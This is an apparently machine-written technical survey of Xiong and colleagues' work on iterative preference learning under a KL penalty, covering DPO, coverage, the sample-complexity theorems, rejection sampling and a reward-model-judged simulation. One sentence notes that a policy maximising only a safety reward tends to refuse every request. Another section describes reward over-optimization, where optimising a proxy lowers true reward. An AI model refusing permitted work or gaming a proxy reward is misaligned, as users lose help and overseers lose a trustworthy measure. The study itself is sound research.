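# Iterative Preference Learning under a KL Constraint: The 2024 Paper by Xiong and Colleagues

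## The training problem, and why a fixed set of comparisons is not enough

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Training normally starts from a model that already follows instructions and penalises it for drifting far from that start. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) analysed this penalised problem mathematically and argued that a model should train in rounds, with new comparisons of its own latest answers in each round. Wei Xiong and Hanze Dong wrote the paper with Chenlu Ye, Ziqi Wang, Han Zhong, Heng Ji, Nan Jiang and Tong Zhang. Most of the eight were then at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Salesforce AI Research or the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They posted the first version in December 2023 and revised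 it until May 2024. They gave a talk on the work at an ICLR workshop that spring and published it at ICML in July 2024. Both are large machine-learning conferences.

### Rewards and the penalty

A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is everything the model writes back. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability π(a|x) to each possible response a. This rule π is called a policy, and the starting model is the reference policy, π₀. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response the judge preferred.

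To get from labels to something a model can maximise, Xiong and colleagues make the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a hidden reward r(x, a), here between 0 and 1, and

P(judge prefers a to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the prompt "How do I housebreak a puppy?" has only two possible responses: a stock reply with reward 0.5 and a step-by-step plan with reward 0.8. The judge picks the plan 57% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The formula also rules out circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

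Earlier theory of RLHF mostly asked for the policy with the highest average reward. That average is linear in the probabilities, so the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response and always gives the same answer. Xiong and colleagues object that nobody wants such a model. A policy that purely maximises a "safety" reward, for instance, tends to refuse every request. Practitioners were already maximising something else:

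J(π) = average reward under π − η · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that are rare under π₀. A larger η keeps π closer to π₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is there to keep the model close to responses on which the learned reward is accurate, and to keep its responses varied.

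### The Gibbs policy, and DPO

The penalised problem has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Since r(a) = η log e^(r(a)/η), the reward and the penalty merge into a single logarithm:

J(π) = −η Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / (π₀(a) e^(r(a)/η)) ].

The quantity under π(a) is not yet a policy, because it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum Z = Σ π₀(a) e^(r(a)/η) and divide by it, which gives G(a) = π₀(a) e^(r(a)/η) / Z. Then

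J(π) = η log Z − η · KL(π ‖ G).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = G, so G is the only maximizer. G is the Gibbs policy, which reweights the starting model's probability of each response by exp(reward/η) and then normalizes. For any other policy π, the objective is lower by exactly η · KL(π ‖ G).

Suppose the starting model gives the stock reply 90% of the time and the plan 10%. At η = 1, reweighting raises the plan's probability only slightly, to 0.13. At η = 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, the ratio of the plan's probability to the stock reply's grows by a factor of e³, about 20. The plan's probability rises to 0.69, but the stock reply still keeps 0.31 despite the strong pull towards reward. At this η, the objective J is 0.53 for the starting model, 0.57 for a model that always gives the plan,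 and 0.61 for the Gibbs policy.

For a real model, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, and computing it is hopeless. The standard way round this was to fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then improve the policy by trial and error with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that is heavy on memory and touchy to tune. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). They solved the Gibbs formula for the reward:

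r(x, a) = η log( G(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) + η log Z(x).

The troublesome Z depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. So Z cancels. In the puppy example, 0.1 × [log(0.69/0.1) − log(0.31/0.9)] gives back 0.3, the true difference in reward. Putting a trainable policy π in the place of G yields a loss for each pair with preferred response w and rejected response l:

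−log σ( η log( π(w|x)/π₀(w|x) ) − η log( π(l|x)/π₀(l|x) ) ).

Minimising the sum of these terms is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting of the Bradley–Terry model, except that the language model serves as the reward model.

### What counts as new data

DPO in its original form trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Xiong and colleagues call learning offline if no new human labels are collected once training has begun, however much new text the model generates. PPO against a frozen reward model is therefore offline, although the model generates new responses at every step. So is RSO (rejection sampling optimization), which runs DPO on filtered samples from the model. Online learning collects new comparisons during training, and hybrid learning starts from an existing set and adds to it. By their account, Anthropic and Meta were already working in rounds, giving crowdworkers updated models about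 once a week. For Llama 2, Meta started from 1.5 million open-source pairs and collected about 1.4 million more.

Many authors use "online" for any method that samples from the current model, regardless of who or what labels the samples. The two usages lead to different readings of the same theorem.

### What unlimited data can leave open

The case for new labels rests on a short argument about coverage in an appendix to the paper. Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those that the best policy would give. For example, suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, with η = 0.1, and the data compare A with B many times but never include C.

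| Response | π₀ | Reward | Gibbs policy | Equal DPO loss, C rare | Equal DPO loss, C dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.376 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.614 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

With infinitely many comparisons of A and B, DPO learns exactly how likely they should be relative to each other, with B 1.63 times as likely as A. All three policies on the right of the table have that ratio, so all three have the lowest possible loss. But C's probability, which should be 89%, could still be 1% or 99%, because more comparisons of A and B don't determine it.

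Xiong and colleagues derive the condition that, for every response, the optimal policy's probability divided by the data source's probability must stay finite. Read literally, this condition is weak, because a language model gives every string of text some tiny probability, so data sampled from π₀ would satisfy it in the limit of infinite data. Real datasets are nowhere near that limit. The offline dataset that Xiong and colleagues built for their simulation had two responses per prompt. In practice, the problem is poor coverage more than absent coverage, and it slows learning badly. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons an offline learner needs is proportional to how poor the coverage is.

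A fair objection to the table is that it treats each probability as independently adjustable. In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this sharing can help DPO raise the probability of good responses that are absent from the data. Without parameter sharing, DPO can just as well raise the probability of bad ones. In practice, then, C's share depends on how the network generalises rather than being arbitrary, but no judge has checked that generalisation.

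Song and colleagues also made the appendix argument precise in a theorem. DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimum only under global coverage, where π₀ gives reasonable probability to any response that any policy might produce. Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning requires π₀ to cover only the policies within some KL distance of itself. This requirement is weaker because PPO computes the KL penalty on responses drawn from the current policy, so a policy that puts a lot of probability on C is penalized. The DPO loss uses only responses in the dataset, which doesn't contain C, so it misses this shift.

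That theorem compares two methods that learn from the same fixed preference data, so it doesn't support buying labels. Both methods are offline in the sense of Xiong and colleagues, but one also uses unlabelled samples. Song and colleagues proposed a repair for DPO that needs no new labels, a penalty computed on the model's own samples, and it beat plain DPO on summarisation and on chat benchmarks. In the three-response example, a penalty that only chose among the policies with equal loss would put C at about 0.22, close to where it started. This is a sensible default, but it's still far from 0.89, and reaching that value requires someone to compare C with another response.

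### The same gap in a reward model

A separate reward model has the same problem. If it is fitted only to A and B, it can give C any score between 0 and 1. Depending on that score, the Gibbs policy gives C a probability anywhere from 0.1% to 96%, assuming A and B keep their true scores. If C were instead bad, with a true reward of 0.2, and the reward model scored it at 0.9, optimising against that model would raise the average estimated reward from 0.61 to 0.86 but lower the average true reward from 0.47 to 0.24.

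This is called reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge and treating its scores as the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels and then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell as optimization continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n sampling (which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest) and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

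Xiong and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward to the limited coverage of the proxy's training data. The proxy learns from responses generated by π₀, so it is accurate near π₀, but optimisation moves the policy away from π₀. Gao and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. They showed that simple independent noise in the proxy would slow the rise in gold reward but could not reverse it, so something else must cause the fall.

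They also found that, in their runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The penalised policy stopped at a smaller distance, but at any given distance it had no more gold reward than an unpenalised one. They warn that this result may be sensitive to settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage from a bad estimate of C but does not improve the estimate.

How far a policy can safely travel on a given amount of data remained vague until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a stylised model in which the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

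s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The data part of the bound comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws beats the average by about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations. For every other response the best guess is still the average. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further drift buys nothing. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation. It's a discouraging curve for anyone hoping to fix the problem by sheer volume, since going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about a tenth.

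Under the independence assumption, a label on one response provides no information about any other. Xiong and colleagues instead assume that reward is a linear function of a limited number of features, so a well-chosen comparison is informative about many responses at once. Their theorems on what new data can achieve depend on this linearity assumption.

### Other projects that trained in rounds

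Several groups began running DPO in rounds during the same winter. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "Iterative DPO" that December in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, and used a fixed external reward model to supply the labels. In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did without an external reward model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four candidate responses to each prompt, graded them on a five-point scale, and trained on the ones it graded highest and lowest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, its win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4% over three successive models.

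Snorkel AI, a data-labelling company, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in three rounds, using a small external ranking model called PairRM to choose the best and worst of five responses. The trained model scored 30.2 on the same benchmark, placing third on the leaderboard at the time. The company cautioned that the benchmark's judge favours long answers, that PairRM may too, and that its own model had become wordier.

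None of these projects had people label the new answers. Xiong and colleagues still class the Snorkel recipe as online because they treat PairRM as the judge whose preferences count. In their own simulation, a large reward model also replaces people. Self-grading differs because the judge changes along with the model, and errors in its preferences can reinforce themselves.

The projects also differ in how they restrain the model. Yuan and colleagues start each round from the previous round's model, and so does Snorkel AI. If that model also becomes the reference for the penalty, the restraint weakens with each round. Each round multiplies the policy by another factor of e^(r/η), so T rounds against the same reward give a policy proportional to π₀ e^(Tr/η), which is the Gibbs policy for a penalty of η/T. In the puppy example, ten rounds at η = 1 raise the plan's probability from 0.1 to 0.69,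 the same as a single round at η = 0.1. Xiong and colleagues make this criticism of an older family of policy-gradient methods, which in their view still maximise unpenalised reward in the long run. They keep π₀ as the reference throughout, and in their simulation they retrain from π₀ in every round on all the comparisons gathered so far.

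## What the proofs show about fixed and fresh data

Because π₀ stays fixed as the reference, every round of training aims at the same Gibbs policy. Xiong and colleagues prove three theorems about how many comparisons it takes to get close to that policy. One covers a fixed dataset, one covers a good fixed dataset supplemented with fresh comparisons, and one covers fresh comparisons alone. A policy π is close if the shortfall J(π\*) − J(π) is small, where π\* is the Gibbs policy of the true reward r\*.

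All three theorems make the same assumptions. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩. The learner knows the feature map φ, whose vectors have length at most 1, but not the weights θ, whose length is at most B. Judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. The learner can also compute the Gibbs policy exactly for any reward function. This last assumption removes the difficulty of training a language model, so the theorems cover the number of labels needed but not the computation. The label counts are finite because the reward is linear in the features. A comparison of A with B can therefore reveal something about a response C that no judge has seen, provided that C differs from A along the same features.

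### Measuring what the data leave open

A label depends only on the difference in reward between two responses, so it is informative only about the features in which they differ. Write z = φ(x, a¹) − φ(x, a²) for that difference, and collect the past comparisons in a matrix

Σ = λI + z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + …, with λ a small positive constant.

The uncertainty of a new pair is then √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z). For example, suppose there are two features, detail and tone, with λ = 1, and the data contain 99 comparisons of responses that differ only in detail, by one unit. A new pair that differs only in detail, by one unit, has uncertainty 0.1, while a pair that differs only in tone, by one unit, has uncertainty 1. Adding another detail comparison would change almost nothing, but adding one such tone comparison would lower the tone pair's uncertainty from 1 to 0.71.

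With high probability, the error in the estimated reward difference is at most β times the uncertainty. The factor β grows roughly as √d/γ, where γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the slope of the sigmoid at a reward gap of B.

Errors in the reward turn into a shortfall in the policy as follows. If r̂ is the estimated reward and π̂ its Gibbs policy, then for any policy π in the class

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r\* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r\*] − η · KL(π ‖ π̂).

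The first term is how much r̂ underestimates the reward of π's responses, and the second is how much it overestimates the reward of π̂'s responses. In the puppy example at η = 0.1, suppose r̂ scores the plan 0.6 instead of 0.8 and scores the stock reply correctly. Then π̂ chooses the plan 23% of the time instead of 69%. When π is π\*, the three terms are 0.138, −0.046 and −0.047, which add up to a shortfall of 0.045.

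### Theorem 1: a fixed dataset

The second term is the difficult one, because optimising against r̂ favours the responses that r̂ overrates. Pessimism subtracts the error bar from every estimated reward, so that r̂ is almost never too high. The error bar on the responses of π remains, and Theorem 1 bounds the shortfall by 2β times their average uncertainty, measured relative to a reference point such as the average features of π₀. The bound holds for any π, not only the optimum, so pessimistic offline learning competes with every policy that the data cover well, but it has no useful guarantee against the others.

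Xiong and colleagues give two versions of the penalty. The first is a single penalty on the policy's average features. Since π₀ has no uncertainty relative to itself, with high probability this version trains a model no worse than π₀, however poor the data is. The second penalises each response separately, which gives a weaker bound but is easier to run. In DPO, this means adding Γ(w) − Γ(l) inside the sigmoid, where w is the winning response, l is the losing one, and Γ is a response's error bar. When a response that the data covers poorly wins, training then raises its probability by less.

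In the earlier example where no judge ever saw response C, pessimism helps keep the policy from favoring C when the reward model overrates it, but it provides no way to find out if C is the best response.

### Theorem 2: a good dataset plus fresh comparisons

For online learning, Xiong and colleagues give the two policies different roles. The main agent is the Gibbs policy of the current best-fitting reward, with no pessimism. The enhancer need not be a good model itself, as long as comparing its responses with the main agent's is informative. In each round the learner takes m prompts, draws one response to each prompt from each policy, obtains the preference labels and refits the reward on all the data collected so far.

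Theorem 2 uses π₀ as the enhancer. The proof splits the shortfall into the error in comparing the main agent with π₀ and the error in comparing π\* with π₀. The first error shrinks because the algorithm collects comparisons between the main agent and π₀. For the second, the theorem relies on the offline data. When the offline and online sets are about the same size, as they were for Llama 2, reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of (d² + dC²)/(γ²ε²) comparisons in total, where C measures how poorly the offline data cover the difference between π\* and π₀.

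The sample count doesn't establish that RLHF benefits from online exploration, although Xiong and colleagues present the result as showing this. The count's coverage assumption is already enough for the offline method of Theorem 1 to work, and it doesn't reflect any improvement in coverage from the fresh data. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that as the main agent approaches π\*, comparing it with π₀ becomes nearly the same as comparing π\* with π₀, so C should fall. The argument is plausible, and later papers have proved versions of it.

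### Theorem 3: no good dataset to start from

Theorem 3 drops the coverage assumption. The enhancer is now the policy whose average features are most uncertain relative to the main agent's, subject to the constraint that η times its KL divergence from the main agent does not exceed the uncertainty gained.

The limit is there because, with high probability, π\* always satisfies it. The main agent is optimal for the estimated reward, so π\* can beat it by no more than the error in that estimate, and this bounds how far apart the two policies can be. Since π\* is among the candidates, the enhancer's uncertainty is at least as large as π\*'s. If the enhancer's uncertainty is low, the main agent must therefore be close to optimal. Uncertainty cannot stay high for long, because each informative batch enlarges Σ in the direction just explored, and there are only d directions.

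The theorem sets the batch size at m = d/(γ²ε²) and the number of rounds T at the smallest n with n ≥ d log n. Read literally, n = 1 will do, since log 1 = 0. The sensible reading is the larger solution, beyond which the inequality always holds. Leaving out constants and further logarithms, the formula gives these counts:

| d | ε | B | Batch size | Rounds | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
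| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 26,000 | 36 | 930,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.6 million | 36 | 93 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 23 million | 36 | 810 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.6 million | 9,100 | 24 billion |

In the first row, γ is about 0.197. Ten features are very few for a reward model, and a shortfall of 0.1 is a loose target, because the untrained starting model in the puppy example is only 0.08 below the optimum. Yet the total is already two thirds of what Meta collected for Llama 2, and the labelling would take eight months at one round a week. The formula is therefore unsuitable for planning a labelling budget. It is useful because it doesn't depend on the coverage of an initial dataset or the number of possible responses.

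Raising B from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of labels needed by about 870. At a reward gap of 5 the judge picks the better response 99.3% of the time, so telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 4 takes a great many labels. Xiong and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which corresponds to B = 1. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 1 means that judges prefer the best possible response to the worst only 73% of the time, though real comparisons are often more clear-cut.

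The theorem guarantees that at least one round produces a good main agent, but not that the last round does. The proof bounds the total uncertainty over T rounds, so at least one round must be no worse than average. The algorithm therefore uses a validation set to pick its final model. The enhancer is also hard to compute in practice, because a neural network's uncertainty has no closed-form expression and practitioners have to use proxies.

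### Why the KL penalty makes learning cheaper

These counts grow as 1/ε², as is usual in problems without a KL penalty, which suggests that the proofs do not exploit the penalty. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), by Heyang Zhao, Quanquan Gu, and two co-authors of the Xiong paper, Chenlu Ye and Tong Zhang, reduced the order to 1/ε for small ε.

The reason follows from the exact formula for the shortfall, J(π\*) − J(π̂) = η · KL(π̂ ‖ π\*). Both policies are Gibbs policies built on the same π₀, so if Δ = r̂ − r\* is the error in the reward, then

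log( π̂(a)/π\*(a) ) = Δ(a)/η − constant.

For small errors, expanding the divergence gives KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) ≈ Var(Δ)/(2η²), where the variance is over responses drawn from π\*. The shortfall is therefore about Var(Δ)/(2η), which is quadratic in the error. With n well-placed comparisons, the error shrinks as 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/(ηn). Reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/(ηε) comparisons.

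In the puppy example, when r̂ underrates the plan by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the shortfall is 0.045, 0.012 and 0.003, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. The proof of Theorem 3 does not capture this because it multiplies the error in θ by the feature difference between π̂ and π\*, then bounds that difference by a rough constant, even though the difference shrinks along with the error.

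Zhao and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm learning from preferences needs at least on the order of 1/(ηε) or 1/ε² comparisons, whichever is smaller, to reach a shortfall of ε. (Here η follows Xiong and colleagues' definition, which is the inverse of Zhao and colleagues'.) The two rates are equal when ε = η. If η = 0.1, the 1/(ηε) rate requires about a tenth as many comparisons as the 1/ε² rate for a shortfall of 0.01, but no fewer for a shortfall of 0.1.

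Their algorithm changes its sampling policy only once. It first collects comparisons from π₀ until the estimated reward is within about η of the truth everywhere. The intermediate Gibbs policy then gives every response at least about 1/55 of the probability it has under the policies that matter for the final error, and a single batch from this policy is enough to finish. Poor coverage lengthens the first stage but does not multiply the number of comparisons needed in the second. This makes the informal argument behind Theorem 2 rigorous, although it assumes that π₀ covers every response reasonably well.

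Both stages still depend exponentially on the reward range B. With comparisons, each has a factor of e^B, which grows 55-fold as B goes from 1 to 5. If judges gave numerical scores, the factor would be B², which grows 25-fold over the same range. Zhao and colleagues attribute the exponential to the curve of the sigmoid and note that it is common in the RLHF literature. Kim and colleagues call the corresponding factor in their own analysis a crude bound and mostly set it aside by assuming bounded rewards.

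### Is deliberate exploration necessary?

In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) removed the coverage assumption by using optimism, the reverse of pessimism. The algorithm adds the error bar to the estimated reward, so it tries poorly understood responses. They bounded the regret, which is the shortfall summed over all rounds. A shortfall that shrinks as 1/√t adds up to about √T over T rounds, while one that shrinks as 1/t adds up to about log T. After a million rounds, these totals are about 1,000 and 14, ignoring constants. Their proof is for numerical rewards, such as whether a mathematics solution is correct, but they expect known techniques to extend it to comparisons.

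An exploration bonus is about as hard to compute for a language model as the enhancer, which is a reason to do without it. Wu and colleagues did so in 2025 with a greedy algorithm that pairs the current Gibbs policy with π₀, as in Theorem 2, but starts without an offline dataset. They proved a logarithmic bound on its regret, but the bound also grows with the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a learner that fits its past data can still be wrong about new data. This dimension can be large for a rich class of reward functions. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analysed the same algorithm and removed that dependence, while the regret still grows only as a power of log T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any two Gibbs policies built on π₀ differ in the probability of any response by a factor of at most e^(2/η), so every response that a later policy might favour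 has had some chance of being sampled from the start.

That same factor multiplies the regret bound. It rises from about 7 at η = 1 to 485 million at η = 0.1, where the guarantee is worthless in practice. Wang and colleagues say that greedy sampling has the better bound only when the penalty is strong. In their simulation, which used three prompts, three responses and numerical rewards, greedy sampling had much lower regret than an exploration bonus under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret under weak ones.

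Kim and colleagues studied an even simpler procedure, the closest to what people run in practice. The current model generates both responses, DPO trains on the newest batch, and π₀ remains the reference. They attribute its success to coverage improving by itself. A first batch from π₀ moves the policy somewhat closer to π\*. The new policy covers π\* better, so a second batch of the same size leaves a smaller error. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

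The result requires linear rewards and Bradley–Terry preferences, as before. It also requires that π\* vary its responses along every feature, that coverage worsen in a regular way with distance from π\*, and that each batch exceed a threshold proportional to C, the coverage number of the starting region. Let ε now be the distance between the learned and the true weights, and let R be the radius within which the weights lie, which is about 1/η for rewards of ordinary size. Ignoring constants and the dependence on d, an offline learner needs C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε). With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give a million comparisons for the offline learner and about 46,000 for on-policy DPO.

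Shrinking the error by a constant factor each round is consistent with the 1/ε lower bound of Zhao and colleagues, because ε measures distance between weights in one paper and KL divergence in the other. The KL divergence is at most the square of the distance, so R²/ε² comparisons under the first definition are of order 1/ε under the second. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically, but each batch has to be large enough for the final accuracy.

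Poor coverage still affects on-policy DPO once, in the first batch. C can be as large as e^(2R), which for R = 10 is the same 485 million, though Kim and colleagues point out that it may be far smaller. If π₀ almost never produces a good response, the first batch won't contain one and the improvement cannot start. Theorem 3 includes an enhancer for this case. Kim and colleagues instead propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed in advance to vary every feature. This removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds, while the enhancer needs about d rounds and a new calculation for each. However, designing that distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt.

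### When the reference moves as well

All these guarantees keep π₀ as the reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when both the sampling and the reference change with the model. It mainly studies IPO (identity preference optimization), a relative of DPO that maximises the chance of winning a comparison instead of a Bradley–Terry reward, and reports the same qualitative behaviour for DPO.

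If people's preferences rank the responses consistently and the reference is always the latest model, the probability of the top response approaches one and the policy's entropy falls towards zero. This agrees with the earlier calculation that T rounds with a moving reference amount to a penalty of η/T. Partial anchoring to π₀ prevents complete collapse, but a weak penalty can still leave the policy very concentrated.

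Circular preferences make the policy oscillate instead. Take three responses, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a, as in rock-paper-scissors. Let α be the weight of the current model in the reference and s the share of comparisons sampled from it. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy keeps cycling if

α² + a²s²/(3η²) > 1.

A fixed reference (α = 0) does not always prevent oscillation. When all comparisons are sampled from the current model and η = 0.1, a 68% majority around the circle is enough to cause it. A stronger penalty or more data from a fixed source restores convergence.

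Chen and colleagues also ran these dynamics on preference tables built from human ratings of four responses per prompt. 118 of the tables were circular and 4,924 were consistently ordered. Stronger feedback from the model produced more cycling in the circular tables and more concentration in the ordered ones. The researchers picked a rating criterion at random for each pair, such as helpfulness for one and verbosity for another, so the proportion of circular tables does not estimate how often people's preferences are circular.

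Xiong and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a fixed π₀. Under these assumptions, the choice of which responses to compare affects how fast the policy approaches π\*, but does not change π\*.

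## The simulation with a reward model as the judge

The theorems describe a learner that can compute Gibbs policies exactly. Xiong and colleagues ran a simulation on Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to test whether fresh comparisons also help a neural network trained with DPO. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model, here UltraRM-13B, replaced the human judge and supplied the gold reward.

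### Two ways to spend 77,000 labels

The prompts came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations between people and an assistant. A copy of the base model, fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred answers, wrote two responses to each training prompt, and UltraRM-13B picked the better one. Filtering out low-quality responses left 77,000 comparisons. Another 20,000 samples went into fine-tuning the starting model π₀. The penalty η was 0.1 throughout.

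The offline arm had all 77,000 comparisons from the start. The hybrid arm started with 25,000 of them and obtained labels for 52,000 new pairs during training. The main strength of this design is that both arms used the same number of labels, so a difference between them can't come from one having more.

Xiong and colleagues even gave the offline DPO model an advantage by choosing its checkpoint based on gold reward on validation prompts. They did this because the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss usually didn't have the highest gold reward, which could come as late as the second or third pass through the data. A real offline learner couldn't choose a checkpoint this way without querying the judge again.

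### Hybrid training, round by round

Xiong and colleagues call their family of algorithms Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback (GSHF), and the hybrid version with DPO is Hybrid-GSHF-DPO. In the first round, DPO trains π₀ on the 25,000 offline comparisons. The resulting model and π₀ then each generate one response per prompt for about 26,000 new prompts, and UltraRM-13B labels the pairs. The second round applies DPO to π₀ again, using the old and new pairs together. The second model and π₀ generate another batch of pairs in the same way, and the third round trains π₀ on all 77,000 pairs.

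Three rounds of training thus use only two batches of fresh labels. An early model influences a later one only through the responses it contributed to the data. Pairing the current model with π₀ follows Theorem 2, but three rounds are far fewer than the theorem requires, even with ten features.

### Rejection sampling, and why it wastes samples

A hybrid model could beat offline DPO because of the new labels, or simply because it trained on better responses. A useful comparison is therefore RSO, which generates new responses but collects no new labels. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*.

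RSO first fits a reward model to the offline comparisons. It then draws responses from π₀ and keeps each one with probability

exp( −(r_max − r(a)) / η ),

where r(a) is the estimated reward and r_max is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. The reward model labels pairs of the accepted responses, and DPO trains on those pairs.

The filter turns samples from π₀ into samples from the Gibbs policy. Suppose π₀ generates 1,000 drafts in the puppy example at η = 0.1, and treat repeated drafts as separate responses. About 100 are step-by-step plans, which have the top reward, so the filter keeps them all. The other 900 are stock replies. Their reward is 0.3 lower, so the filter keeps each with probability e^(−3), or 5%, leaving about 45. Plans make up 100 of the 145 remaining drafts, or 69%, which matches their probability under the Gibbs policy.

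The drawback is that the filter discards many drafts. A draft whose reward is 1 below the best survives with probability e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. Xiong and colleagues use this as the overall survival rate when the average draft is 1 below the best, which is pessimistic because a few good drafts among many bad ones raise the overall rate. In the puppy example, the average draft is 0.27 below the best. Their formula gives a survival rate of 7%, but the filter keeps 14.5% of drafts.

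In practice, an RSO run draws a fixed number of drafts, such as eight, rather than 22,000, and keeps two. When η is very small, this amounts to keeping the two with the highest estimated reward. Liu and colleagues note that Anthropic and Meta used "rejection sampling" in their own reports to mean keeping the top few of N. The kept responses can then approximate the Gibbs policy poorly, because that policy may put most of its probability on text that eight draws from π₀ almost never include.

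### Lowering η in stages

Multi-step RSO, which Xiong and colleagues propose as a remedy, aims at a series of Gibbs policies with smaller and smaller η. At each stage, DPO trains a model on the filtered samples, and that model writes the drafts for the next stage. If the drafts come from the Gibbs policy for η₁ and the target is the one for η₂, a response that falls short of the best by g survives with probability

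exp( −g · (1/η₂ − 1/η₁) ).

The acceptance rate is the same at every stage if 1/η rises in equal steps. With g = 1 and eleven stages, η goes from 1.1 to 0.55 to 0.37 and so on down to 0.1, and each stage accepts e^(−10/11), or about 40%, of its drafts. An accepted response takes about 2.5 drafts per stage, or 27 over all eleven, instead of 22,000. This reduction depends on DPO reproducing each intermediate policy well. Xiong and colleagues argue that the stages add no significant computation, because practitioners already train models at several values of η to see which works best.

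The experiment used three stages of 25,000 prompts each, with η at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These values are unevenly spaced in 1/η. For a shortfall of 1, the acceptance rates would be 14%, 26% and 0.13%, so almost all of the difficulty is in the last stage. Values of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1 would have given 3.6% at every stage.

The experiment used a much milder filter than this. The training settings list a rejection-sampling coefficient, which replaces η in the filter, of 0.5 for RSO and 3 for multi-step RSO. At a coefficient of 3, a response whose reward is 1 below the highest passes the filter 72% of the time. Neither run filtered its samples for η = 0.1, so the experiment doesn't test the acceptance-rate argument. If multi-step RSO does better, a more likely reason is that an improved model generates the samples at each new stage.

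### Gold rewards

Xiong and colleagues measured gold reward on 5,000 held-out HH-RLHF prompts and 5,000 prompts from a different dataset, UltraFeedback. They set the zero point of the reward at π₀'s score on the test prompts. The simplest method they compared, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), imitates the preferred responses.

| Model | Gold reward, HH-RLHF | Gold reward, UltraFeedback | Gold win rate against DPO, HH-RLHF | Gold win rate against DPO, UltraFeedback | Average length |
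|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | −0.21 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | – | – | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 54% | 55% | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63% | 64% | 240 |
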